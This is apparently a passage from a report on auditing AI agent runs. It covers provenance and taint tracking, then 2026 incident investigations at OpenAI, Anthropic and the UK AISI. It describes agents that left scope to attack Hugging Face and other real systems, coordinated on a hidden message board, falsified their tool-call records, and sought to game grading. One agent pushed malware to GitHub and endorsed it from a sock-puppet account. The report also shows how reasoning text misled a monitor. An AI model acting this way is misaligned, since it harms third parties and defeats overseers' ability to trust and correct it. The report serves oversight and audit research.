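Half of the links the software makes for this command are false, even though it makes a link only when it finds a single candidate. A more complete monitor would help more than a better matching rule.

Process ancestry is usually stronger evidence than time, but it may not distinguish agents that run in parallel. Two agents may share one harness process, so all their commands have the same parent. Their time windows also overlap, and they may use the same programs and file names.

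Shared identifiers avoid much of this guesswork. *AgentTriage* (2026) matches a tool call to its result only if both have the same call identifier, which works even when calls to the same tool finish out of order. A harness could extend this to system events by giving the identifier to each process it starts, for instance in a setting that child processes normally inherit. The identifier would be lost if the command passed its work to a program that was already running.

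*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) suggests that linked records can make it much easier for an auditor to identify which agent in a group is responsible for a problem. The auditor's score, which penalises both missing a responsible agent and blaming the wrong one, was 29.7% with ordinary communication logs and 95.5% with added records of planning, routing and outputs. The added records also contained more information about each agent, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the identifiers.

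### The deletion and the unreported request

Suppose that the operator of the seven-step run had used a harness log, a kernel monitor and a proxy. The records for step 5 might look like this:

| Time (seconds) | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Harness | Tool call: run the migration script |
| 0.1 | Kernel | The harness starts process 412, which runs the script |
| 0.9 | Kernel | Process 412 deletes 37 files and the old folder |
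| 3.3 | Kernel | Process 412 starts process 415 |
| 3.4 | Kernel | Process 415 connects to an outside address |
| 3.4 | Proxy | Encrypted connection to the same address, 2 kilobytes sent |
| 4.0 | Harness | Tool result, with one line about the deletion |

Process ancestry connects both effects to the tool call. Process 415 descends from process 412, which the harness started to run the script, and no other call was in progress. The other clues would have been less useful, because the command contains neither the folder's name nor the server's address, and the request came well outside AgentSight's half-second window. A snapshot of the project from before step 5 would confirm the deletion and show what was in the folder.

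The provenance graph shows the deletion without relying on a line of printed output, and it now includes the missing network request. The contents of the request are still unknown. If the kernel monitor had also recorded process 415 opening a password file just before it connected, the auditor would have good reason to suspect theft. But as Wong and Chen stress, reading a file and then using the network doesn't prove that the program sent the file's contents.

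These records don't change what the agent knew about the request, because nothing put them into its context.

### What the fetched page contained

If the log entry for the fetch at step 2 gives only the page's address, it doesn't show what the tool received. If the project corrected its changelog the next day, an auditor who then opened the address would not find the false statement and might conclude that the agent had made it up.

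Two visits at the same moment can return different pages, because a server may tailor its response to the visitor's location, login or software. The fetch tool may then shorten the page, remove its formatting or have another model summarise it. To establish what the agent saw, the auditor needs the text that the tool returned. The original page is worth saving too, because it shows what the tool left out. A screenshot is a poor substitute because it doesn't show instructions hidden in the page's code, like those in the AgentSight test.

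Wong and Chen's software can save such content under its SHA-256 hash. Identical pages then need only one copy, and an auditor can check whether a saved page has changed. The software preserves only what it receives, sometimes in reformatted form, and for some agent frameworks it saves no content unless the operator changes the default.

A hash of the page is much less useful than the page itself. If the auditor found an old copy in a web archive, a matching hash would establish that it was the same page. The auditor would learn little from a mismatch, because a different date or advertisement changes the hash even when the false statement is identical.

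### Tracking where untrusted data went

Once the auditor has the page, they need to find out what it could have influenced. Information-flow tracking marks data from an untrusted source and passes the mark on to whatever receives that data.

Agent-Warden applies the same principle to everything an agent touches. When a marked agent writes a file, Agent-Warden marks the file. If an unrelated program then reads that file, it marks the program too, even if the program ignores everything it read. When a marked process finishes, Agent-Warden also marks the process that started it, even if that process used nothing from the finished one.

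Marks are harder to assign once data enters a language model, because the model can paraphrase a page or let it influence a decision without repeating any of it. Wang and colleagues name Fides and CaMeL among the systems that track untrusted data through agents. Fides labels the tools that bring in such data and the tools that can do harm, then applies rules to the paths between them. CaMeL separates the model that can act from a restricted model that handles untrusted content. Both aim to stop attacks during a run, but an auditor could also use their labels to see which untrusted sources might have influenced a tool call's arguments.

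*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system for auditing agent runs after they finish. NeuroTaint first checks whether a tool call contains content from an untrusted source. It looks for a unique code that it added to the source during the run, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning, both in the whole source and in short sections of it. If it finds nothing, it gives a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. The answer is a prediction, so it is weaker evidence than a replay.

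Cai and colleagues tested both NeuroTaint and Fides on 400 scenarios. Untrusted data reached or influenced a sensitive tool call in half of them.

| | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Real influence flagged (of 200) | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms (of 200) | 16 | 106 |

Fides flagged scenarios almost equally often whether or not influence had occurred, so its flags barely helped distinguish the two cases. It treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence, but many harmless runs contain such a path. For example, a research agent always reads web pages before it writes a report.

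The comparison may be unfair to Fides. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios and ran both systems. Fides flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, possibly because of how they connected it. On InjecAgent, an existing set of attacks that tests for unsafe actions instead of influence, the two systems did almost equally well.

NeuroTaint's false alarms would also matter more if untrusted data rarely influenced sensitive tool calls. If it influenced 1% of them and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

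In the seven-step run, a system that marked everything the model wrote after reading the changelog would run into dependency explosion again. NeuroTaint would probably link the sentence about the folder to the page by its wording, but to link the command it would have to rely on a model's prediction. An unmarked item can be more informative than a marked one, because if the tracking covered every route into the context, including files and memory, the auditor could rule out the page as an influence on that item.

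## Case report: the investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The seven-step run has one agent and one transcript, but in July 2026 OpenAI had to account for the actions of about 1,200 agents over several days. It later let outside investigators try to reconstruct what the agents had done. Unlike most outside auditors, these investigators could read the agents' full reasoning text.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many had impossible tasks and looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board. Some found a way onto the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging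 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on its servers and copied some private data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

### What the investigators could use

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked mainly from two sets of records:

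- About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text, many of them millions of tokens long.
- A copy of the main message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the whole set came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators could interview OpenAI's researchers and request more data, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and restricted researchers' access to it. (The other 5% or so used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.)

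Without the main model, the investigators couldn't replay most of the decisions to test, for example, whether an agent would have joined the attack without the other agents' messages.

### Tracing messages between agents

The agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could post under any name, so the investigators searched the transcripts for the tool call that wrote each message and for the agents that later read it. This connected one run to another and gave the context needed to understand the messages, which were often little more than strings of abbreviations.

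The history of personal mailboxes on the board shows why this was worth doing. One agent created a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, and another created a similar one about five hours later. The investigators think the second agent came up with the idea independently, because its reasoning text describes the mailbox as a new convention, although the order alone suggests copying. Later, a third agent opened an existing mailbox, wrote that it would adopt the convention and created its own, so what it read, wrote and did all point to copying.

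The investigators built a database from the transcripts and found about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages in it, far more than they found on the board. They attribute much of the excess to messages that agents tried and failed to post, and some to duplicates. The board is therefore better evidence that a message arrived, though a transcript can show that an agent tried to send it.

### Reconstructing the times

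The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them, so the investigators estimated them from points where the current time appeared in a transcript, for example when an agent ran a command that printed the date.

Between two points where an agent saw the time, the investigators assumed that every message took equally long. If an agent saw the time 14:00 at message 100 and 14:30 at message 160, they would date message 120 to 14:10. This estimate would be badly wrong if a single command had taken up most of that half hour.

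They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the surrounding ones. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered the easy parts of the transcripts.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as an outside check. The ten times that the investigators had read directly from the transcript were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes. Some of the investigators' times near the start or end of a transcript may still be off by hours.

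The main events in METR's report match the dated list in OpenAI's technical report, which the investigators didn't see before publication. The investigators report that an agent found Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July and that the first commands ran on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 on 11 July. OpenAI gives the times as 09:41 and 16:07. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because the investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details. The reports also differ on how many working credentials the agent found, with two in METR's and 14 in OpenAI's.

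### How much of the activity the records covered

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators matched only three of these to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later matched six of the 15, and its own larger sample suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

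OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It had selected these with a simple search for ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time an AI analyst found the exact tool call behind 93. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action. (The rows in METR's table of these results add up to 101, so one of the smaller counts is probably off by one.)

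The investigators concluded from this sample that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. With only 100 messages, the Wilson interval allows true figures as low as about 95% and 86%. Because the sample came only from the board, it couldn't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. Agents also used other channels, though the investigators' searches suggested that these carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

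The larger dataset changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts, so a report based on the original two-day visit would have missed this.

### Missing and false entries

Many transcripts had gaps because of container resets. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. When one reset, the agent's transcript lost its most recent part and the agent's memory went back to an earlier state, but messages it had already posted stayed on the board. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board.

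Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent's lost activity. After the reset, the agent saw them on the board and wrote that it didn't remember sending them. The board can be evidence that an agent once had some information, but after a reset the agent may no longer have had it when it took a later action.

Other transcripts ended too early. One sampled message appeared on the board half an hour after its likely author's transcript ended, and another two hours after. These gaps matter most when investigating how runs finished. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down, but they don't know why.

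About 7% of the transcripts contained tool-call records that the agents had falsified. An auditor therefore can't assume a transcript is accurate just because ordinary software wrote it. Hash chains and signatures can't expose entries that were false when they were recorded, so the auditor would need a record that the agent couldn't alter, such as an outside service's log.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. But their search missed at least one case they already knew about, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find, so the 7% is probably an underestimate. OpenAI's technical report appears to conflict with this finding. It acknowledges that agents tried to manipulate their tool records, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. Both accounts could be right if the graders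 and monitors read different records from the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

The investigators also searched for agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning text to fool the scoring software, and found none. In many cases, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about falsifying their tool records. It is unusual for an agent's own account to help expose false records, as it did here.

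### What the agents wrote about their limits

The reasoning text is strong evidence that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack "outside intended scope" and continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The investigators found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test, but they searched samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so this finding doesn't give a reliable rate for all 700 agents.

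These admissions show that those agents had not misread the limits of their task, but the investigators found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

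The reasoning text also showed why agents that could produce the correct flags spent days looking for another way to pass. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving their tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scoring software would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

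Their reason for attacking Hugging Face is less clear. OpenAI's first statement, in July, described the agents as trying to steal test solutions. The investigators concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. An AI analyst labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scoring software and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring software for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

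The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI's August report still presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scoring. Access to the full reasoning text narrowed the possible motives but did not show which one mattered most.

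### Relying on AI analysts

A small team could not have read all of the transcripts. Even if each had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 years of full-time work for the whole set. The investigators instead used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these often managed agents of their own. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

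These analysts searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and rated the most relevant passages. Other analysts then read the highest-rated examples and wrote up the findings. The investigators caught several errors:

- One analyst left out a large amount of data when making a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
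- A third described an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

When the investigators had another analyst review the last case, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. More generally, the investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This could have made the agents in the report look better intentioned or more impressive than they were.

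The results also depended on how strict the investigators' criteria were. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at about 50%.

Spot checks were difficult because a short passage of reasoning or a message from the board made little sense without a lot of context. The analysts' output came to well over a thousand pages, was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators say they had to defer substantially to the analysts.

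GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a useful check.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only those later dates. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

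OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so readers see paraphrases of some of the others. It also removed details of how often containers reset and how the main model was trained.

Critics objected that this gave OpenAI too much control for anyone to call the investigation independent. The dates excluded the agents' first message boards in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The initial two days on site were too few for so much material. Some critics also argued that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company.

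METR concedes part of this last point. Its investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and sharing more data each time.

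The way the dataset grew supports both sides, because OpenAI expanded it in response to a measured gap, but the decision was OpenAI's. On 3 August, the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set, saying that a complete one would take substantially longer to assemble. It provided the larger set after the investigators' next draft warned that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity.

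The criticism has more force for some findings than for others, because the investigators could check some of OpenAI's statements but not all of them:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agents in the dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity | METR traced a sample of messages |
| The main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unapproved communication through Artifactory | OpenAI's estimate, which METR did not investigate carefully |
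| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's assurance; METR noticed no sign of redaction |
| No critical steps between 26 June and 6 July were missing | OpenAI's assurance; METR saw one transcript from that period |
| Agents did not materially alter the board's records | METR considers this likely, but agents had administrator access before OpenAI copied the board |

Even the first row compares two sets of records from OpenAI. To avoid relying on OpenAI for the records, an investigator would need either the right to collect them directly or copies that OpenAI had given to a third party before the incident.

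### What OpenAI was monitoring

The agents produced reasoning text throughout the attack, but OpenAI did not monitor it automatically. The company already ran automated monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure what the models could do.

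OpenAI monitored its computer systems for signs of intrusion, and its technical report describes three alerts. On 27 June, a monitor detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A second alert on 5 July followed an Artifactory outage, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The third alert came on 19 July, six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face.

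OpenAI then tied the agents to the attack by comparing records with Hugging Face, so no one had to rely on the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to its own break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system during its investigation.

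OpenAI says that its current monitors of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour. METR's investigators did not check the claim, because safeguards were out of scope.

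An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. As early as May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signs should have led to a faster response. The responders to the June alert had already identified the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not realise it existed or how significant it was.

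## Case reports: reviews by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and observation from outside

Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The Claude models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's own tests mostly wrote that their targets were simulated or were part of the exercise. Anthropic at first took these statements to reflect what the models believed. About six weeks later, after further experiments, it concluded that it had relied on them too heavily.

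### Anthropic's July review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Staff found three incidents, involving six runs. A later search added a fourth:

| Model | Runs | What it did | What it wrote about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
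| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, which 15 outside systems installed | Simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | Simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside machine after its own target became unreachable | Part of the exercise |

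As in ExploitGym, the model in each of the seven runs had to retrieve a flag, this time by breaking into a fictional company's machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had false information about their environment and had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as simulations. It was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

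Both arguments relied on what the models had written, and one transcript contained evidence that didn't fit either argument well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that certified its connections and partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

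### A wider search and a different reading

The July search used AI agents to look through the transcripts, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They included the fourth incident, which occurred in January.

Staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is limited reassurance, because with only four cases the Wilson interval is consistent with the scan missing almost half of such incidents. The people who designed the scan also knew what those four looked like.

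Some details changed along with the count. The July description of the Opus 4.7 runs included stolen credentials and access to a database, and the September assessment adds that the model deleted a user's account. A correction on 10 September changed the reported number of systems the internal model had entered from several to one.

The larger change was in the explanation. Anthropic still regarded the open connection as the immediate cause, but now also blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence selectively to justify what it was doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

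### Testing Mythos 5's stated belief

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly did so in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1%. (Three is well under 1% of the run's 1,881 actions, so the percentage presumably covers only some of them.)

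Part of this gap may be justified, because the copies were asked a direct question without background, while the original model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. That was a good reason to expect a simulation. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but not how much weight it should have given them against the prompt.

Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it had committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, that share had fallen to about 15%. It was near zero after the first context compaction, including when the model published the package, and jumped to about 40% after the second. If an auditor had asked only once, the answer would have depended heavily on where they paused the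 run.

The most useful evidence came from replay, which Anthropic calls resampling. Researchers restarted the run at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. They edited the latest tool result, or inserted a new one, to include signs that the internet was real or fake. They let the model continue for five turns while another Claude model simulated the tools.

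If the model had attacked because it believed the internet was fake, evidence that the internet was real should have reduced the attacks, but it made little difference. At action 67, this evidence raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action 58, the model acted outside its sandbox in between 74% and 89% of replays, whether the evidence pointed to a real internet, a fake one or neither.

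The belief did matter, however. When researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A stated possibility of harm was not enough to stop Mythos 5, which apparently needed near-certainty. This fits recklessness better than the honest mistake Anthropic described in July.

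The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. In a separate one-turn test from action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time, so the rate depends on how researchers set up and graded the replay. A language model did the grading, and the edited tool results could not perfectly reproduce the original environment.

Another experiment measured how long an instruction kept its force. Researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, at different distances from a harmful action:

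| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

All the versions with a reminder had the same instruction in the context, so an instruction logged as "seen" can affect an agent's behaviour in quite different ways. An auditor who found the reminder three turns before an attack could establish that the agent had received it, but could not assume that it still had its full effect.

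Anthropic also used a tool that turns Mythos 5's internal activity into short written descriptions. The model explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions. The tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real at 44 of them (19%). Because the tool can invent content, Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

Anthropic's researchers still place the most trust in reasoning text and answers to follow-up questions, because they have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is hard to reconcile with their own results. The July reading was wrong because it relied on reasoning text. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when it was promised that the operators wouldn't read the reply. Replays have to use artificial edits, but they don't depend on the model's account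 of itself.

### The model that stopped, and the one that thought it had permission

Replay also undermined the July argument about the internal research model. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The original transcript was accurate but recorded an unusual outcome.

Recognising the company mattered, because the stopping rate fell to zero when researchers replaced the real name with a fictitious one. Researchers also wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves. The model always stopped after a statement that the environment was real, and never after one that it was simulated. It stopped 14% of the time after a neutral opening, so the interruption itself accounted for at most a small part of the effect.

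A low chance of stopping at any one point doesn't mean the model would have continued for long. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 43%. If the same reasoning kept leading the model to the same decision, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Some of the results support the July emphasis on the setup. When researchers gave the internal model a permitted way to end a broken task, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abort its task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. Anthropic has not studied that run with replays.

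Opus 4.7's attack depended on a different belief. When asked during the run whether its target was a real company, the model said yes 89% of the time, so more evidence that the company was real could change little. The model acted against the target in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of replays that included a registration record showing an established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

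These replays are better evidence than what Opus 4.7 conceded under questioning. It first claimed authorisation in 75% of its answers, then always withdrew the claim when researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system. The second question strongly hints at the answer, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the model already knew it lacked authorisation. The replays show that the model would have acted differently if its context had included information about permission.

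### When reasoning persuades the monitor

Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors over the transcripts to see whether it would have caught the incidents. This monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reviews runs after they finish and looks mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were involved. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

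For the internal research model, removing the reasoning would have had the opposite effect. The monitor caught that incident, but probably only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. The tool calls and results did not set off the monitor, perhaps because they gave little sign that the targets were real.

A reviewer could therefore run the monitor with and without the reasoning text and examine the runs where the results differ. Running it both ways would have caught both incidents, though the test doesn't show how many harmless runs this approach would also flag. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block actions during a run, catch these behaviours reliably. Like OpenAI's improved monitors, they came after the incidents, so their success with these behaviours is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar ones.

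### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team checked the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

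Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then searched the whole set with automated scans and manual reading, and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October 2026, gives the same count for Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

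Nine in 43 is 21%, but the 43 attempts weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single agent's sustained effort.

That agent was trying to get its malicious code accepted. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the agent's public posts beside a summary of its reasoning. After another user warned that the proposed change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to endorse the code. It then publicly thanked the second account for its independent verification.

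AISI's conclusions about this episode rest on different records:

| Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Data left the test machine through Tor | Network monitoring |
| Two accounts defended the malicious change | Public posts on GitHub |
| One agent controlled both accounts | The run's transcript |
| The agent timed the endorsement to look independent | Its reasoning text, in summary |
| The agent knew that the maintainers were real people | Unsettled |

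The evidence of deception is strong because the stated plan matches the posts that followed. The timing, the second account and the thanks would be hard to explain unless the agent meant readers to think that someone else had reviewed the code. But the agent might have planned the same thing for readers it believed were simulated, so the plan doesn't show whether it thought it was deceiving real people. In August, AISI described its evidence on that question as mixed.

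In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar but weaker results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

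One objection is that a model in a simulated replication is right to call it a simulation. Anthropic had the same problem with its own replication, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least some of what it encountered was fake.

This also makes the apparent improvement in newer models hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, because a version of Mythos 5 that practised more on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits showed less biased reasoning. But that evidence also comes from simulated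 tests, where a model that behaved better because it recognised the test would get the same score.

Nobody at AISI was monitoring the runs live, and the unsanctioned activity had begun three days before the alert. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Center, says the common failure in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents was a lack of monitoring.

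### Activity seen only from outside

An outside observer usually has no transcript and sees only what an agent leaves on public websites. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five such cases from September and October 2026. Several involve urlquery, a public service that opens a web address and reports what it finds.

It is sometimes possible to work out an agent's task from its requests. In one case, two sets of requests used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. Transluce connected them to a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge for AI models. In one set, the agent had split its code across 42 web addresses, so part of its working was visible in the requests. The inference is weaker when there is no known question to match. Transluce describes a series of searches through five newspaper archives only as a potential new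 task.

Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown in both cases. It could name models in an investigation of public benchmark runs, where agents based on MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 tried to register with the EPA, the US environmental regulator, and to get past checks designed to block bots. Transluce could not establish that any attempt to get past the checks had worked, though the websites' own logs might show whether any did.

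Intent is even harder to determine. Transluce calls some of the agents it found "rogue", including those that appear to have used aggressive methods to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. The word implies that an agent went beyond what its operator wanted. An observer can't establish this from web requests alone, because an agent told to get the data by any means would leave the same traces. Without other evidence, the observer may not even be able to rule out a person using an ordinary script.

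The Mythos 5 incident would have been just as hard to interpret from PyPI's side. A new account with a disposable email address published a malicious package, and PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour without having to identify who was behind it. A human criminal could have left the same evidence as an AI model in a misconfigured test.

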